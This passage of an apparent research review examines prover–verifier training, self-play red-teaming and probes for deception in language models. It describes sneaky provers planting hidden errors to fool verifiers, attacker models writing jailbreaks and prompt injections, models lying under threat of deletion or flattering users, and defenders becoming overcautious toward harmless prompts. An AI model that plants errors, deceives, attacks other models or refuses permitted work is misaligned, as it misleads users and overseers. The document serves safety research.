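To see whether the two roles write differently, Kirchner and colleagues trained very small classifiers to predict which role had produced a solution. They trained a separate classifier for each prover checkpoint, at intervals of 400 steps, using a small dataset balanced between the roles. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the classifier rates a random helpful solution as more likely to be helpful than a random sneaky one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

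Under SRC, the AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed close to 0.5 throughout the last round. Under CGC, the roles were easy to tell apart throughout training.

Easy separation harms the verifier, even if the aim is to keep the roles distinct. Suppose the verifier's training data contain 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions. The helpful prover wrote 90 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones, and the sneaky prover wrote the rest. If every sneaky solution opens with the same stock phrase, a verifier that rejects solutions only when they contain the phrase classifies 180 of the 200 correctly without checking any mathematics. It accepts the 10 wrong solutions that the helpful prover wrote, and it will accept any later sneaky solution that leaves the phrase out.

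Such a verifier would be especially bad at catching leakage, because it accepts anything that looks like the helpful prover's work. The next sneaky prover can also fool it quickly by copying the helpful style. Once the training data include wrong solutions in that style, the phrase no longer helps the verifier, which has to rely on features more closely tied to correctness. This process appears to have worked under SRC, since the styles converged as the verifier became more robust.

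Training worked less well under CGC. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to match the helpful prover's scores fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose only from round 5. The sneaky prover's accuracy dropped quickly while its scores rose slowly. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that each role soon settled into its own style, which made it easy for the verifier to tell them apart. They did not test this, for example by rewriting all solutions in one style before training the verifier. They acknowledge that more rounds might have helped.

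The near-chance result under SRC may simply have arisen because both roles were mostly writing correct solutions, which would naturally look alike. In later rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to bring its accuracy below 10%, so it may still have been writing many correct solutions for much of the last round. SRC can penalise these less than unconvincing wrong ones. A classifier trained only on wrong solutions from both roles would better test whether the helpful prover's mistakes resemble the sneaky prover's.

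The classifier was also deliberately weak. It could detect surface features such as layout and stock phrases, but a larger model might still have told the roles apart in the last round.

The network might produce the two roles' text in different ways even if no reader could tell the texts apart. Kim and Lee print two solutions to the library-book problem, both generated after eight rounds of their decoupled game. The correct total is 168. Both solutions state that people borrowed 42 books yesterday and compute 3 × 42 = 126 for today. The faithful translator then gives 168 as the answer, and the sneaky translator gives 126.

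The two prompts are worded almost identically, but one gives 168 as the answer to reproduce and the other gives it as the answer to avoid. Determining whether the network uses the same internal features for both would require measuring its activations.

The faithful solution also never adds 42 and 126. Kim and Lee present it as an improvement because it is shorter and more direct, but readers have to do that addition themselves, and it is the only step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

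### One solver and two translators

The decoupled game, with its frozen solver and its faithful and sneaky translators, is the closest thing to a test of whether the late fall can be avoided. OpenAI's team had suggested this split partly because training pressure on a model's working could encourage the model to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee sampled 16 of the solver's solutions to each training problem and trained the translators on them for eight rounds. The sneaky translator sees the same solution as the faithful one, along with the true answer.

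In the two rounds whose training curves Kim and Lee report, the faithful translator did not get worse late in the round, and the share of answers it kept rose towards 100%. It ended at 99.8%, or about two changed answers among 1,024 test problems, and the translations got only one fewer problem right than the solver did. The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first, so the verifier was apparently becoming more robust here too.

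The faithful translator only has to copy the solver's answer, which its prompt prints in the final line it has to write. A network could still copy a number after losing much of its ability to solve problems. This result therefore doesn't show that decoupling stops the roles from interfering, and it leaves open what sneaky training does to reasoning.

Kim and Lee also changed the reward. In the decoupled game, any translation that doesn't fit its role earns −2, however convincing it is. SRC lets a plausible wrong solution outrank a correct one, and the new reward prevents this. If such rankings caused the fall in helpful accuracy, the new reward could have prevented the fall without any change in how the roles interact.

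A third uncertainty is whether the two translators share weights. Kim and Lee do not say in the main text or the appendix. Their formula for the combined reward has one translator "conditioned on" either role, which suggests a single network with two prompts. But they also give each translator its own symbol and say that both start from "base policies". If the translators have separate weights, they can't interfere, and their stability provides no evidence about what happens when roles share weights. If they do share weights, both roles coexist in a rank-1 correction to the original weights, which would be a more notable result, though still one about copying.

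The reward also does not fully separate the two roles when the solver is wrong. Suppose a translator writes four versions of a solution, all of which keep the solver's answer. After rescaling, the verifier's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Rescaled score | Faithful reward, solver right | Faithful reward, solver wrong | Sneaky reward for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
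| 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 | 1.34 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| −0.45 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver's answer is wrong, reversing the sign of the score discourages only the most convincing errors. With four samples, no rescaled score can exceed about 1.73, so even with the sign reversed, a version that scores above average always earns more than the −2 given to one below average. The faithful translator therefore does best with a moderately convincing version of the wrong solution. The sneaky translator may also follow the solver's wrong reasoning if that seems likely to fool the verifier, so both roles can write persuasive versions of the same mistake.

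This situation is common, since the solver is wrong on 43% of test problems. It probably arises less often in training, because Kim and Lee trained the solver on the same half of the problems that they later used for the translators. The faithful reward can itself produce a convincing wrong solution, so finding one under the faithful prompt is not a sign of leakage in this game.

### Runs that would separate the explanations

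The most informative run still missing is one that trains a helpful-only prover with the same reward and the same sequence of verifiers. The sneaky solutions that the verifiers need to learn from could come from a second network. If helpful accuracy still fell late in the round, the cause would be the reward or the verifier, but if it kept rising, the cause would be sharing one network between the two roles. The comparison should match the number of helpful solutions each prover trains on, because a two-role prover spends only half of its steps on them.

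Experimenters could also vary the role prompts after training. OpenAI's two prompts differ only in the "dishonest mode" paragraph, so a model that has learned to plant a flaw only when that paragraph is present should be helpful under most other prompts. Kim and Lee's prompts describe each role separately, and a prompt that assigns neither role would show which behaviour has become the default. Partial versions of the "dishonest mode" paragraph would show how closely a prompt must match the original to trigger sneaky behaviour.

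Swapping the prompts during training would be a stronger test. One network would be rewarded for correct solutions under the sneaky prompt and wrong ones under the helpful prompt, while a second would train with the usual prompts. If the prompts serve only as labels, both networks should separate the roles equally well. If the network's earlier understanding of words such as "dishonest" helps it keep the roles apart, the network with swapped prompts should take longer to train and make more errors in the role rewarded for correct answers.

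Another missing run would keep the prover's weights from one round to the next. The existing runs don't, which limits direct interference to a single round, but a company that kept training one model would have no such limit. The toy model predicts that the harm would shrink over time, because the network would keep its growing ability to separate the roles. But a real network might accumulate techniques for fooling verifiers, and later training could lead it to use them under the helpful prompt.

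More recent prover–verifier research does not appear to include these controls, partly because much of it doesn't train a sneaky prover. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a prover and a verifier exchange arguments and keep separate conversation histories, but the weights of both stay frozen, so the method can't show whether training in one role affects another. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* does train several roles, but it adds noise to the evidence instead of using a separate adversary.

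The deceptive prover in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which sometimes fooled its verifier, also got its role from a prompt alone. Kim and Lee's untrained sneaky translator could also follow the role prompt, but clumsily. Its output for the library problem reached the right answer, moved on to a wrong one, and then included a boast that the verifier would be convinced. A model can therefore play a deceptive role to some extent before prover–verifier training, so measuring what the training adds requires comparing the trained model with the untrained one under both prompts.

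## Evidence from red-teaming: one model as attacker and defender, or two

Researchers who train chatbots to refuse harmful requests have run some of the comparisons that the mathematics experiments lack. They use red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In the self-play version, a language model playing the attacker writes prompts intended to elicit bad answers from a defender, which learns to answer them safely. Some systems use one set of weights for both roles and set the role in the prompt, as OpenAI's prover does, while others use two models.

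The attacker corresponds to the sneaky prover and the defender to the helpful prover, which is the role people will use. If practice at attacking carries over to the defender's behavior, a defender that shares its weights with an attacker should be less safe than one trained alone.

### Training one network in two opposed roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, a system in which the attacker and defender share the same weights. Each game starts from a seed, a plain request that may be harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites the seed while keeping its intent, and the defender answers the rewritten version. Both roles reason in private before they write. A separate classifier then judges whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal.

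The defender gains reward for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for complying with harmless ones. The attacker loses whatever the defender gains. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win every game by refusing every request.

Training the same weights on opposed rewards causes a problem. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the attacker wins one game in four. Over four games, the attacker's average reward is −0.5 and the defender's is 0.5. If the algorithm compared all eight rewards with their common average of 0, it would discourage each of the attacker's three losing outputs as strongly as it encouraged the winning one. Much of the update would reflect which role was winning rather than which outputs were good for their role.

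Self-RedTeam avoids this by normalising the learning signal separately for each role, subtracting that role's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, the attacker's success then counts as 1.73 and each failure as −0.58, while the defender's failure counts as −1.73 and each success as 0.58. Liu and colleagues found this step critical for learning both roles in one model, although their ablations don't include a run without it. OpenAI's SRC reward has a similar safeguard, since it compares solutions only within a role.

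They also prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. If some prompt still got an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would then do better by refusing everything. Like the theorem behind OpenAI's experiment, this argument changes one role while holding the other fixed, so it doesn't show whether sharing weights is safe.

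### Whether practice at attacking weakens the defender

Self-RedTeam's main advantage over the mathematics experiments is that it has a control, a model trained only as a defender on a fixed set of prompts. The table shows how often each model answered harmfully when given disguised harmful requests from the WildGuardTest test set, and its chat score, which is its win rate against a stronger model on general instructions.

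| Model | Attack success before training | Defender-only | Self-play | Chat score before training | Defender-only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5% | 25.3% | 17.5% | 21.1 | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.3% | 17.4% | 8.3% | 33.4 | 22.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% | 36.9 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 11.1% | 3.5% | 24.7 | 21.9 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with refusals removed | 47.8% | 27.6% | 17.2% | 19.2 | 10.0 | 10.5 |

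In all five models, the defender that had also practised attacking was harder to fool than the one trained only to defend. This counts against a simple form of leakage, in which learning to elicit harmful answers makes a model more willing to give them. On another test set, DAN, however, the ordinary Llama model did worse after self-play, giving harmful answers to 24.6% of prompts, compared with 19.7% after defender-only training.

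The self-play and defender-only models also differ in more than whether the model plays attacker. The defender-only models apparently trained on plain seeds, while the self-play defenders also trained on seeds freshly rewritten by the attacker, which more closely resemble the disguised requests in the test. That exposure could have helped enough to hide some harm from sharing weights. Self-play also used 50% more training samples, but these may be the attacker's own turns, since half of the seeds went to the attacker first. In that case, the defender role got no more training samples than in the defender-only runs.

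OpenAI's team could not tell whether the second role caused the late fall in the helpful prover's accuracy, and the chat scores bear on that question. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, chat quality fell sharply after self-play, but in the Qwen models it fell by about as much in the defender-only runs. Only the ordinary Llama model lost noticeably more when it also played the attacker. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning and kept both roles, Qwen2.5-14B scored 37.7, slightly above its starting point. So most of the damage in that model came from training it to reason in a fixed format for this reward, and little came from the attacker role. Mixing in ordinary examples of good answers also repaired the damage, bringing the score to 38.1 while keeping both roles and the private reasoning.

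Without a control, a reader might have wrongly concluded that the shared weights caused the fall from 36.9 to 21.0. The same mistake is possible with the helpful prover.

Self-play made some defenders too cautious. On harmless prompts that resemble attacks, the ordinary Llama model complied 98.4% of the time before training, 95.2% after defender-only training and 85.2% after self-play. After self-play without private reasoning, it complied 52.8% of the time. A system with two separate models, discussed below, shows much the same effect, so sharing one model between attacker and defender may not be the cause.

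Liu and colleagues also trained models only as attackers, against a fixed defender, but report only how well those models attack. Giving the models ordinary harmful requests, without the attacker prompt, would test directly for leakage from the attacker role, because they had no defender training that could correct it.

### A direct test of sharing

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, tested the effect of sharing one model between attacker and defender. Their system, Safety Self-Play, also gives one model both roles. A judge scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). For a score $S$, the attacker earns $(S-1)/4$ and the defender $(5-S)/4$, so the two rewards always add up to 1. The system stores cases where either role earned less than 0.5 and returns to them until the model handles them well.

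In one ablation, the attacker and defender were separate models that still trained against each other. The table shows attack success rates averaged over six attack methods.

| Model | No defence | Two models | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.3% | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.4% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-3-8B | 74.9% | 8.0% | 5.3% |

The shared model was the more robust defender in every case. (For one attack on Vicuna, the paper gives two different results for the shared model, and the table uses the worse one.) On average, splitting the model weakened the defense more than removing the stored failures did, although both versions blocked most attacks.

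It is less clear why sharing weights would help. Wang and colleagues argue that a separate attacker is less able to expose weaknesses specific to the defender. An attacker with the defender's own weights may be better at predicting what will fool it. Kirchner and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why a verifier as large as the prover did not become robust, but the ability to predict the other model's mistakes was a problem in their setting, while in red-teaming it produces better training examples.

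Another possibility is that practice at writing attacks teaches the network to recognise them. The model would then use knowledge gained under the attacker prompt when prompted as the defender, so the two behaviours would not be fully separate. This transfer would be useful rather than harmful, because it would help the model resist attacks.

Alternatively, the shared model may have done better simply because it trained more. Its weights receive updates from both roles, while a separate defender's weights receive updates from only one. Wang and colleagues describe the two-model version briefly and don't say whether they matched the number of updates or retuned the settings for it. Until someone controls for these differences, the result is good evidence that sharing need not hurt the defender, but weaker evidence that it helps.

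The capability tests include GSM8K, the grade-school problems used in the prover experiments. After Safety Self-Play, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 87.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 84.5% to 75.3% for Llama-3-8B and from 86.5% to 82.1% for Mistral-3-8B. SafeDecoding, a defence that uses a specialist safety model during generation, lowered the same models' accuracy to 82.4%, 76.2% and 77.6%, so losses of this size also occur without an attacker role. The best comparison would be with the two-model version, but the ablation measures only attack success.

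### The case for separate weights

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against using the same weights for attacker and defender. They expect shared weights to entangle the two objectives, leak learning signals between the roles, and limit the variety and difficulty of the attacks. They also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when suitably prompted will "necessarily be unsafe" as a defender. Their system, AdvGame, trains an attacker and a defender with separate weights.

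It also differs from Self-RedTeam in other ways. The attacker's and defender's rewards aren't exact opposites, because Paulus and colleagues worried that an attacker could win under opposite rewards by making the defender write nonsense. Their attacker has to get the defender to comply when the seed is harmful and to avoid the request when it is harmless. Their judge compares two answers instead of scoring one, and they generate the training text with a running average of each model's recent weights.

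They tested both systems, and several variants of their own, on Qwen2.5-7B. The figures are attack success rates on three sets of harmful prompts.

| System | Weights | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with single-answer scores (GRPO) | Separate | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
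| AdvGame, main version | Separate | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Main version, attacker not trained to attack better | Separate | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Main version without averaged weights | Separate | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The main version of AdvGame was much more robust than Self-RedTeam and kept more of Llama's chat ability, but no row in the table isolates the effect of sharing weights between attacker and defender. The GRPO variant of AdvGame is the closest to Self-RedTeam, but it differs in two ways, with separate weights and a different reward rule. On HarmBench, it was only 1.9 points better than Self-RedTeam, and the main version was another 10.2 points better. On WildJailbreak, those differences were 18.8 and 13.8 points, so separating the weights may matter more there, if the new reward rule didn't cause the improvement.

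In the last row, AdvGame used separate weights but not the averaging, and it did worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three tests. A technical choice unrelated to the roles can therefore change the results by more than the gap between the systems.

Paulus and colleagues also allowed up to 48 hours on 16 processors for each run and used a judge with 32 billion parameters, while Self-RedTeam trained for about two to four hours on four processors of the same type, with a 7-billion-parameter judge. AdvGame's lead was limited to attacks in readable language, the only kind it trains on. One adaptive method that isn't restricted to readable language succeeded in 25.3% of its attacks on AdvGame and 23.4% of those on Self-RedTeam.

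The results for Llama-3.1-8B help explain the excess caution after self-play. Compliance with harmless prompts that resemble attacks fell from 98.8% to 72.8% with Self-RedTeam, 69.9% with AdvGame and 45.6% with the GRPO variant. Separate weights don't prevent the problem. Paulus and colleagues attribute it to a weak attacker, which writes too few difficult harmless prompts to teach the defender not to refuse them.

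The two papers appear to contradict each other, since one reports better defence with shared weights and the other with separate weights. Wang and colleagues changed only whether the weights were shared, so their result is stronger evidence on this question, even though they describe it in little detail. AdvGame shows that a well-built system with two models can beat an earlier system with one, but not that separating the weights caused the improvement.

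### How OpenAI separated its attacker

OpenAI has used separate models at a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started from GPT-5.5's weights and trained against a varied group of defenders. It specialises in prompt injection, where text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, is written to override a model's instructions. The attacker earns reward for a valid, successful attack, and a defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so that model learned from the attacks without having to write them.

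GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9% of attempts in one hard category of attack, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained without a strong automated attacker. In an exercise that GPT-5.6 had not trained on, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. Wallace and colleagues did not train a shared-weight version, so these results show that separation works at scale, but not that it works better than sharing weights.

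Even GPT-Red has more than one role. To preserve its other abilities, the team mixed ordinary training tasks, including instruction following and honesty, into its attack training. The attacker therefore used the same weights to learn to mislead models in one setting and to practise honesty in others. This resembles the prover's alternation between sneaky and helpful problems, and the honesty tasks may restrain leakage as helpful training does.

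The team doesn't report how honest GPT-Red became, or what happened without these tasks. It may have included them because of a specific worry about attack training, or only as the usual guard against lost skills. Comparing versions of GPT-Red trained with and without the honesty tasks to GPT-5.5 on ordinary questions would be a valuable test of leakage.

### When the attacker refuses

Training a model under one prompt can affect its behaviour under another. Llama's developers had trained it to refuse harmful requests from users, and Paulus and colleagues found that the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B also refused to write such requests as an attacker, even though the attacker prompt presents the task as safety testing. They replaced it with a version modified not to refuse.

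This is easy to fix with two models, because the attacker can lose its refusals while the defender keeps them. With shared weights, every update that makes the defender refuse more could also make the attacker refuse, and the defender would then run out of hard examples. Paulus and colleagues list this as one way sharing can fail. The problem evidently didn't stop Self-RedTeam from making the same Llama model more robust, though an attacker prone to refusing could be part of the reason that model became so cautious.

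For provers, the corresponding failure would be a sneaky role that keeps writing correct solutions because the model's training in honesty or accuracy is too strong. OpenAI's prover probably didn't have this problem, since it had no extensive post-training, but a modern assistant might. Researchers who repeat the experiment with a modern assistant should check that the sneaky prover is writing wrong solutions that are meant to look correct before they treat a lack of leakage as evidence that the roles stay separate.

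### Attack skill that refusal tests don't measure

Safety benchmarks test whether a model resists attacks, but not whether it can write them. Wang and colleagues measured both abilities in a model trained in both roles. With the attacker prompt, their trained Qwen2.5-7B wrote attacks that succeeded on 84.5% of HarmBench goals against Qwen3-8B and 59.0% against GPT-4o. Jailbreak-R1, a specialised attacker, succeeded on 83.0% and 57.5%, so learning to defend had not noticeably weakened the shared model's ability to attack.

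The same training run produced a defender that blocked about 98% of attacks and an attacker as good as a specialist. This is what one would expect if the prompt selects which skill the network uses. The result doesn't show whether the two behaviours are separate or whether both roles share a skill that one of them doesn't use.

The red-teaming evidence does lend some support to the claim that a model trained in both roles is unsafe. Anyone who can supply the attacker prompt, or something close to it, has a capable attacker, even if the model behaves well under the defender prompt. This danger exists even without leakage between the roles.

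But separate weights don't fully remove it. In the Qwen experiments, AdvGame's attacker and defender both started as Qwen2.5-7B, a model that would already write attacks when prompted. The defender may have kept that ability. Paulus and colleagues don't report giving their trained defender the attacker prompt, so we don't know whether it is safer than a shared model in this respect.

If self-play leaves the defender with an unused skill at attacking, attacks should be easier to elicit under the defender prompt from a self-play model than from a model trained only as a defender. None of the four papers reports this comparison, so they provide evidence about what the defender does but almost none about what it could easily be made to do.

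### From attackers and defenders to provers

The red-teaming results make it more plausible that one network can serve as both a helpful and a sneaky prover. In those experiments, single networks of 3 to 14 billion parameters learned to act as both attacker and defender without becoming worse at defending.

But attackers and defenders are easier to keep separate than helpful and sneaky provers. An attacker writes a request and a defender answers it, so the roles differ in their task, their input and the form of their output. OpenAI's two provers receive the same problem and write the same kind of solution, and their prompts differ by one paragraph. A network could therefore reuse more of the same mechanisms for both provers, and if it slipped from one role into the other, the text would still look normal.

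The defender can also safely refuse a request when it is unsure, and the theorem behind Self-RedTeam depends on this option. A prover has to write a solution, so if it has partly learned to plant errors, it can't avoid planting them by declining every problem that seems suspicious.

Red-teaming and the prover game differ in how far their rewards encourage a shared skill of pleasing the verifier, the third candidate answer. In Safety Self-Play, the attacker's and defender's rewards always add up to 1, so a change in how harmful the judge finds an answer can't benefit both. In the prover game, a higher verifier score can benefit either role. Red-teaming therefore does little to reward a shared skill of impressing the judge, and the absence of that skill there wouldn't be evidence about whether provers develop one.

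The benefit of sharing weights in Safety Self-Play may not carry over to the mathematics game either. A defender has to recognise tricks, which is the verifier's job in the mathematics game. If writing attacks helps a network recognise them, the natural parallel would be to share weights between the sneaky prover and the verifier. The helpful prover benefits less from this ability because it never judges another prover's solution, though it might use it to catch its own mistakes.

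The GPT-Red results suggest training provers against several verifiers, however this question is resolved. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders pushed it to look for the particular weaknesses of each. Attacks that worked against one of nine defenders did not always work on the others. OpenAI's sneaky prover faced one verifier per round, so several verifiers with different weaknesses might elicit a wider range of errors. They would also make it harder for either role to raise its score by exploiting one verifier's quirks.

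## Measurements inside the network: do honest and deceptive roles share features?

No published study appears to have looked inside a network trained as both a helpful and a sneaky prover. The nearest evidence comes from models that researchers instructed, pressured or fine-tuned to lie. Those experiments address whether a network uses the same internal features each time it misleads someone. However, most of the lies are short false statements, not worked solutions with a hidden flaw, and the models had generally not been trained against a checker.

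### Reading and changing activations

A model's activations form a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. Each layer of the network takes this list as input and adds to it. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that several of the studies use, the list has 8,192 entries, so researchers treat it as a point $h$ in 8,192-dimensional space.

A direction in this space is a vector $v$, and the product $v\cdot h$ measures how far an activation $h$ lies along it. The simplest way to find a direction for lying is to average the activations over many lies and subtract the average over honest answers. A linear probe instead learns the weights that best separate the two groups. Most of the studies report how well a probe distinguishes lies from honest answers as an AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To compare two directions, they use the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the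 directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature has one recognisable meaning, though features match meanings only approximately.

A probe can only show that information is present, so researchers use steering to test whether the network uses it. While the model writes, they either add a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations, replacing $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, or remove the direction by subtracting $(v\cdot h)\,v$ from $h$, where $v$ has length 1. If this changes the model's behaviour more than a change of the same size in a random direction would, the direction affects what the model does.

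### What an instruction to lie changes

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) came close to comparing two role prompts. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B whether factual statements, such as one placing Tokyo in Japan, were true or false. One prompt described an honest assistant, one described a dishonest assistant that must answer incorrectly, and one described neither. Llama judged 97% of the simplest statements correctly under the honest prompt and 10% under the dishonest one.

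In Llama, the average sparse-autoencoder features were almost the same under the honest and neutral prompts, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The dishonest prompt shifted them sharply, most of all between layers 10 and 16 of 32. A few features were active under one prompt and nearly inactive under the other, which supports the idea that some features are specific to a role. If provers work the same way, the helpful prompt changes little about the model's default processing, while the sneaky prompt activates additional features.

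However, Long and colleagues read the activations just before the answer, after the model had processed the words "dishonest" and "incorrectly", so the switch-like features may represent the instruction and not the act of lying. They also conclude that the model keeps the true answer in its middle layers and reverses it later. But they trained separate probes for each prompt to predict the answer the model is about to give, so a successful probe may just be detecting the planned lie.

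*Representations in Motion* (2026) better supports this two-stage account. When models lie, their early and middle layers sort statements by the true answer, and later layers rotate that pattern to produce the false answer. The same happens in sycophancy, where a model endorses a user's mistaken belief, which suggests that the two kinds of falsehood share a process. The pattern was missing when models hallucinated, apparently because they had no stable knowledge to transform. If this held for mathematics, a planted error would start from a correct result inside the network, unlike an accidental error.

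Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, also steered a model, QwQ-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the prompt threatened it with deletion for revealing the truth, it lied at least 60% of the time in every category of fact. They compared its activations on 400 statements with and without the threat, and took the main axis of difference as a deception direction. This direction detected lies with 89% accuracy. Adding it to the activations under a prompt that merely permitted lying raised the rate of lies from 0 to 40%.

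In a second experiment, the team cast the model as a professional with a secret, such as a prison guard who smuggles contraband. Another model rated its answers for dishonesty, and the average rating was 0.70. Steering with a direction built from these role-plays lowered the average to 0.59 or raised it to 0.83, depending on the sign. The team didn't report using the threat direction on the role-plays, so the study doesn't show whether the two settings share a direction.

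In one answer steered with the threat direction, the model concludes in its written reasoning that "The user wants me to lie", although the prompt had only given it the choice. Steering may have made the model treat the prompt as a request to lie. A direction found the same way in a sneaky prover could likewise represent the role prompt rather than any skill at hiding errors.

### How far one direction carries

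The strongest support for a common direction comes from *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026). Mahadik and Skapars had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and asked each the same ten questions. The main axis of variation among the characters' average activations separated the two groups cleanly, with the default assistant near the honest group. The same axis detected lies, with some success, in five datasets that were not used to find it. An 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results. But spin doctors and whistleblowers also talk differently, so the axis may partly capture their manner of speaking.

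*Rift* (2026) reports an even broader pattern in models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. A probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.000, and detectors also transferred between model families. This is also evidence for a common direction, but the models were instructed to tell every lie, so the shared feature could be obedience to that instruction.

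Tests on more varied lies suggest that a model has both general truth directions and ones specific to a single kind of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth, including factual, logical and fictional. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but the probes reached an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on statements that followed a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. A probe trained on all of these cases together did well on each one, so they share a direction that the narrower probes missed. After removing the most general directions, the team also found directions that worked for one kind of truth and almost no other.

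Ying and colleagues also found that training can rearrange these directions. Probes for the other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama before its chat training, and 0.62 afterwards. Prover–verifier training might also move the sneaky role's features away from the rest, so a probe trained on the starting model could fail on the trained one. Steering with specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering with the general direction made it slightly less confident. A network can therefore contain a common signal for truth that has little effect on its answers.

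If a helpful prover misled its readers, it would do so without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared prompts that told Llama-3.1-70B to deceive with prompts that only gave it an incentive to. The deception directions from the two sets of prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

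A mixture would produce values like these. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part $s$ and a part of its own, $u_1$ or $u_2$, and that all three parts have length 1 and are at right angles. Then the cosine is

$$\frac{(s+u_1)\cdot(s+u_2)}{|s+u_1|\,|s+u_2|}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2}=\frac12.$$

Probes trained on unprompted lies were 98% accurate on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies were 89% accurate on unprompted ones, compared with 93% for probes trained on unprompted lies. The gap was much larger when the probe also had to classify the type of lie, and one trained on instructed lies identified only 16% of unprompted fabrications. A probe trained under the sneaky prompt could therefore miss some errors that carry over into the helpful role.

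Steering with the direction from instructed lies also worked on the few unprompted fabrications in Luikham's data. Subtracting that direction made 97% of the answers honest, compared with an average of 35% for random directions. So the shared part appears to influence behaviour, at least in this model.

### When the wording is the same

Probes can also succeed by detecting how liars phrase things. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tried to avoid this in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* by testing probes on pairs with identical answers. They trained the probes on Llama-3.1-8B with 306 true facts, each cut off before its end and placed under an honest or a deceptive system prompt. In each of 27 test scenarios, the question and answer stayed the same, and only the background information made the answer honest or deceptive. The best probe reached an AUC of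 0.992.

The best AUC was only 0.706 on another 371 scenarios, in which the background stayed the same and the answer was either honest or deceptive. The probes had mostly learned to detect a deceptive framing, which affects the activations even when the answer is identical. In this small model, the direction therefore seems specific to the framing. A common direction may be clearer in larger models, since Bajwa and Poesio cite an AUC of 0.964 for a similar probe on the same scenarios in Llama-3.3-70B.

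The role prompt is a framing of this kind, so a probe on provers may be detecting only the "dishonest mode" paragraph.

Bajwa and Poesio's steering also shifted the model's judgement of whether a transcript was deceptive, but its own answers hardly changed, moving by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale of deceptiveness. Steering experiments on provers should therefore measure the solutions they write, not their replies to questions about deception.

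In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt's format fixed as well, so that the main difference was what the model knew. They extended Mahadik and Skapars' characters to 36 roles, some of which claim not to know things they do know, and tested four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. In one dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question that they can answer. Llama-3.3-70B gave the same one-sentence denial, word for word, in 78 lies and 112 honest replies.

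On these identical sentences, the three main persona directions had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.72, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733. On the whole dataset, a direction built only from roles about knowing and denying flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, so it was detecting denials whether or not they were true.

Al Zami and colleagues got better results with a knowledge direction, built from questions the model can answer and questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. It reached 0.793 on the identical sentences in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral. It barely exceeded the random range in Qwen and did not exceed it in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so differences in topic could explain some of this success.

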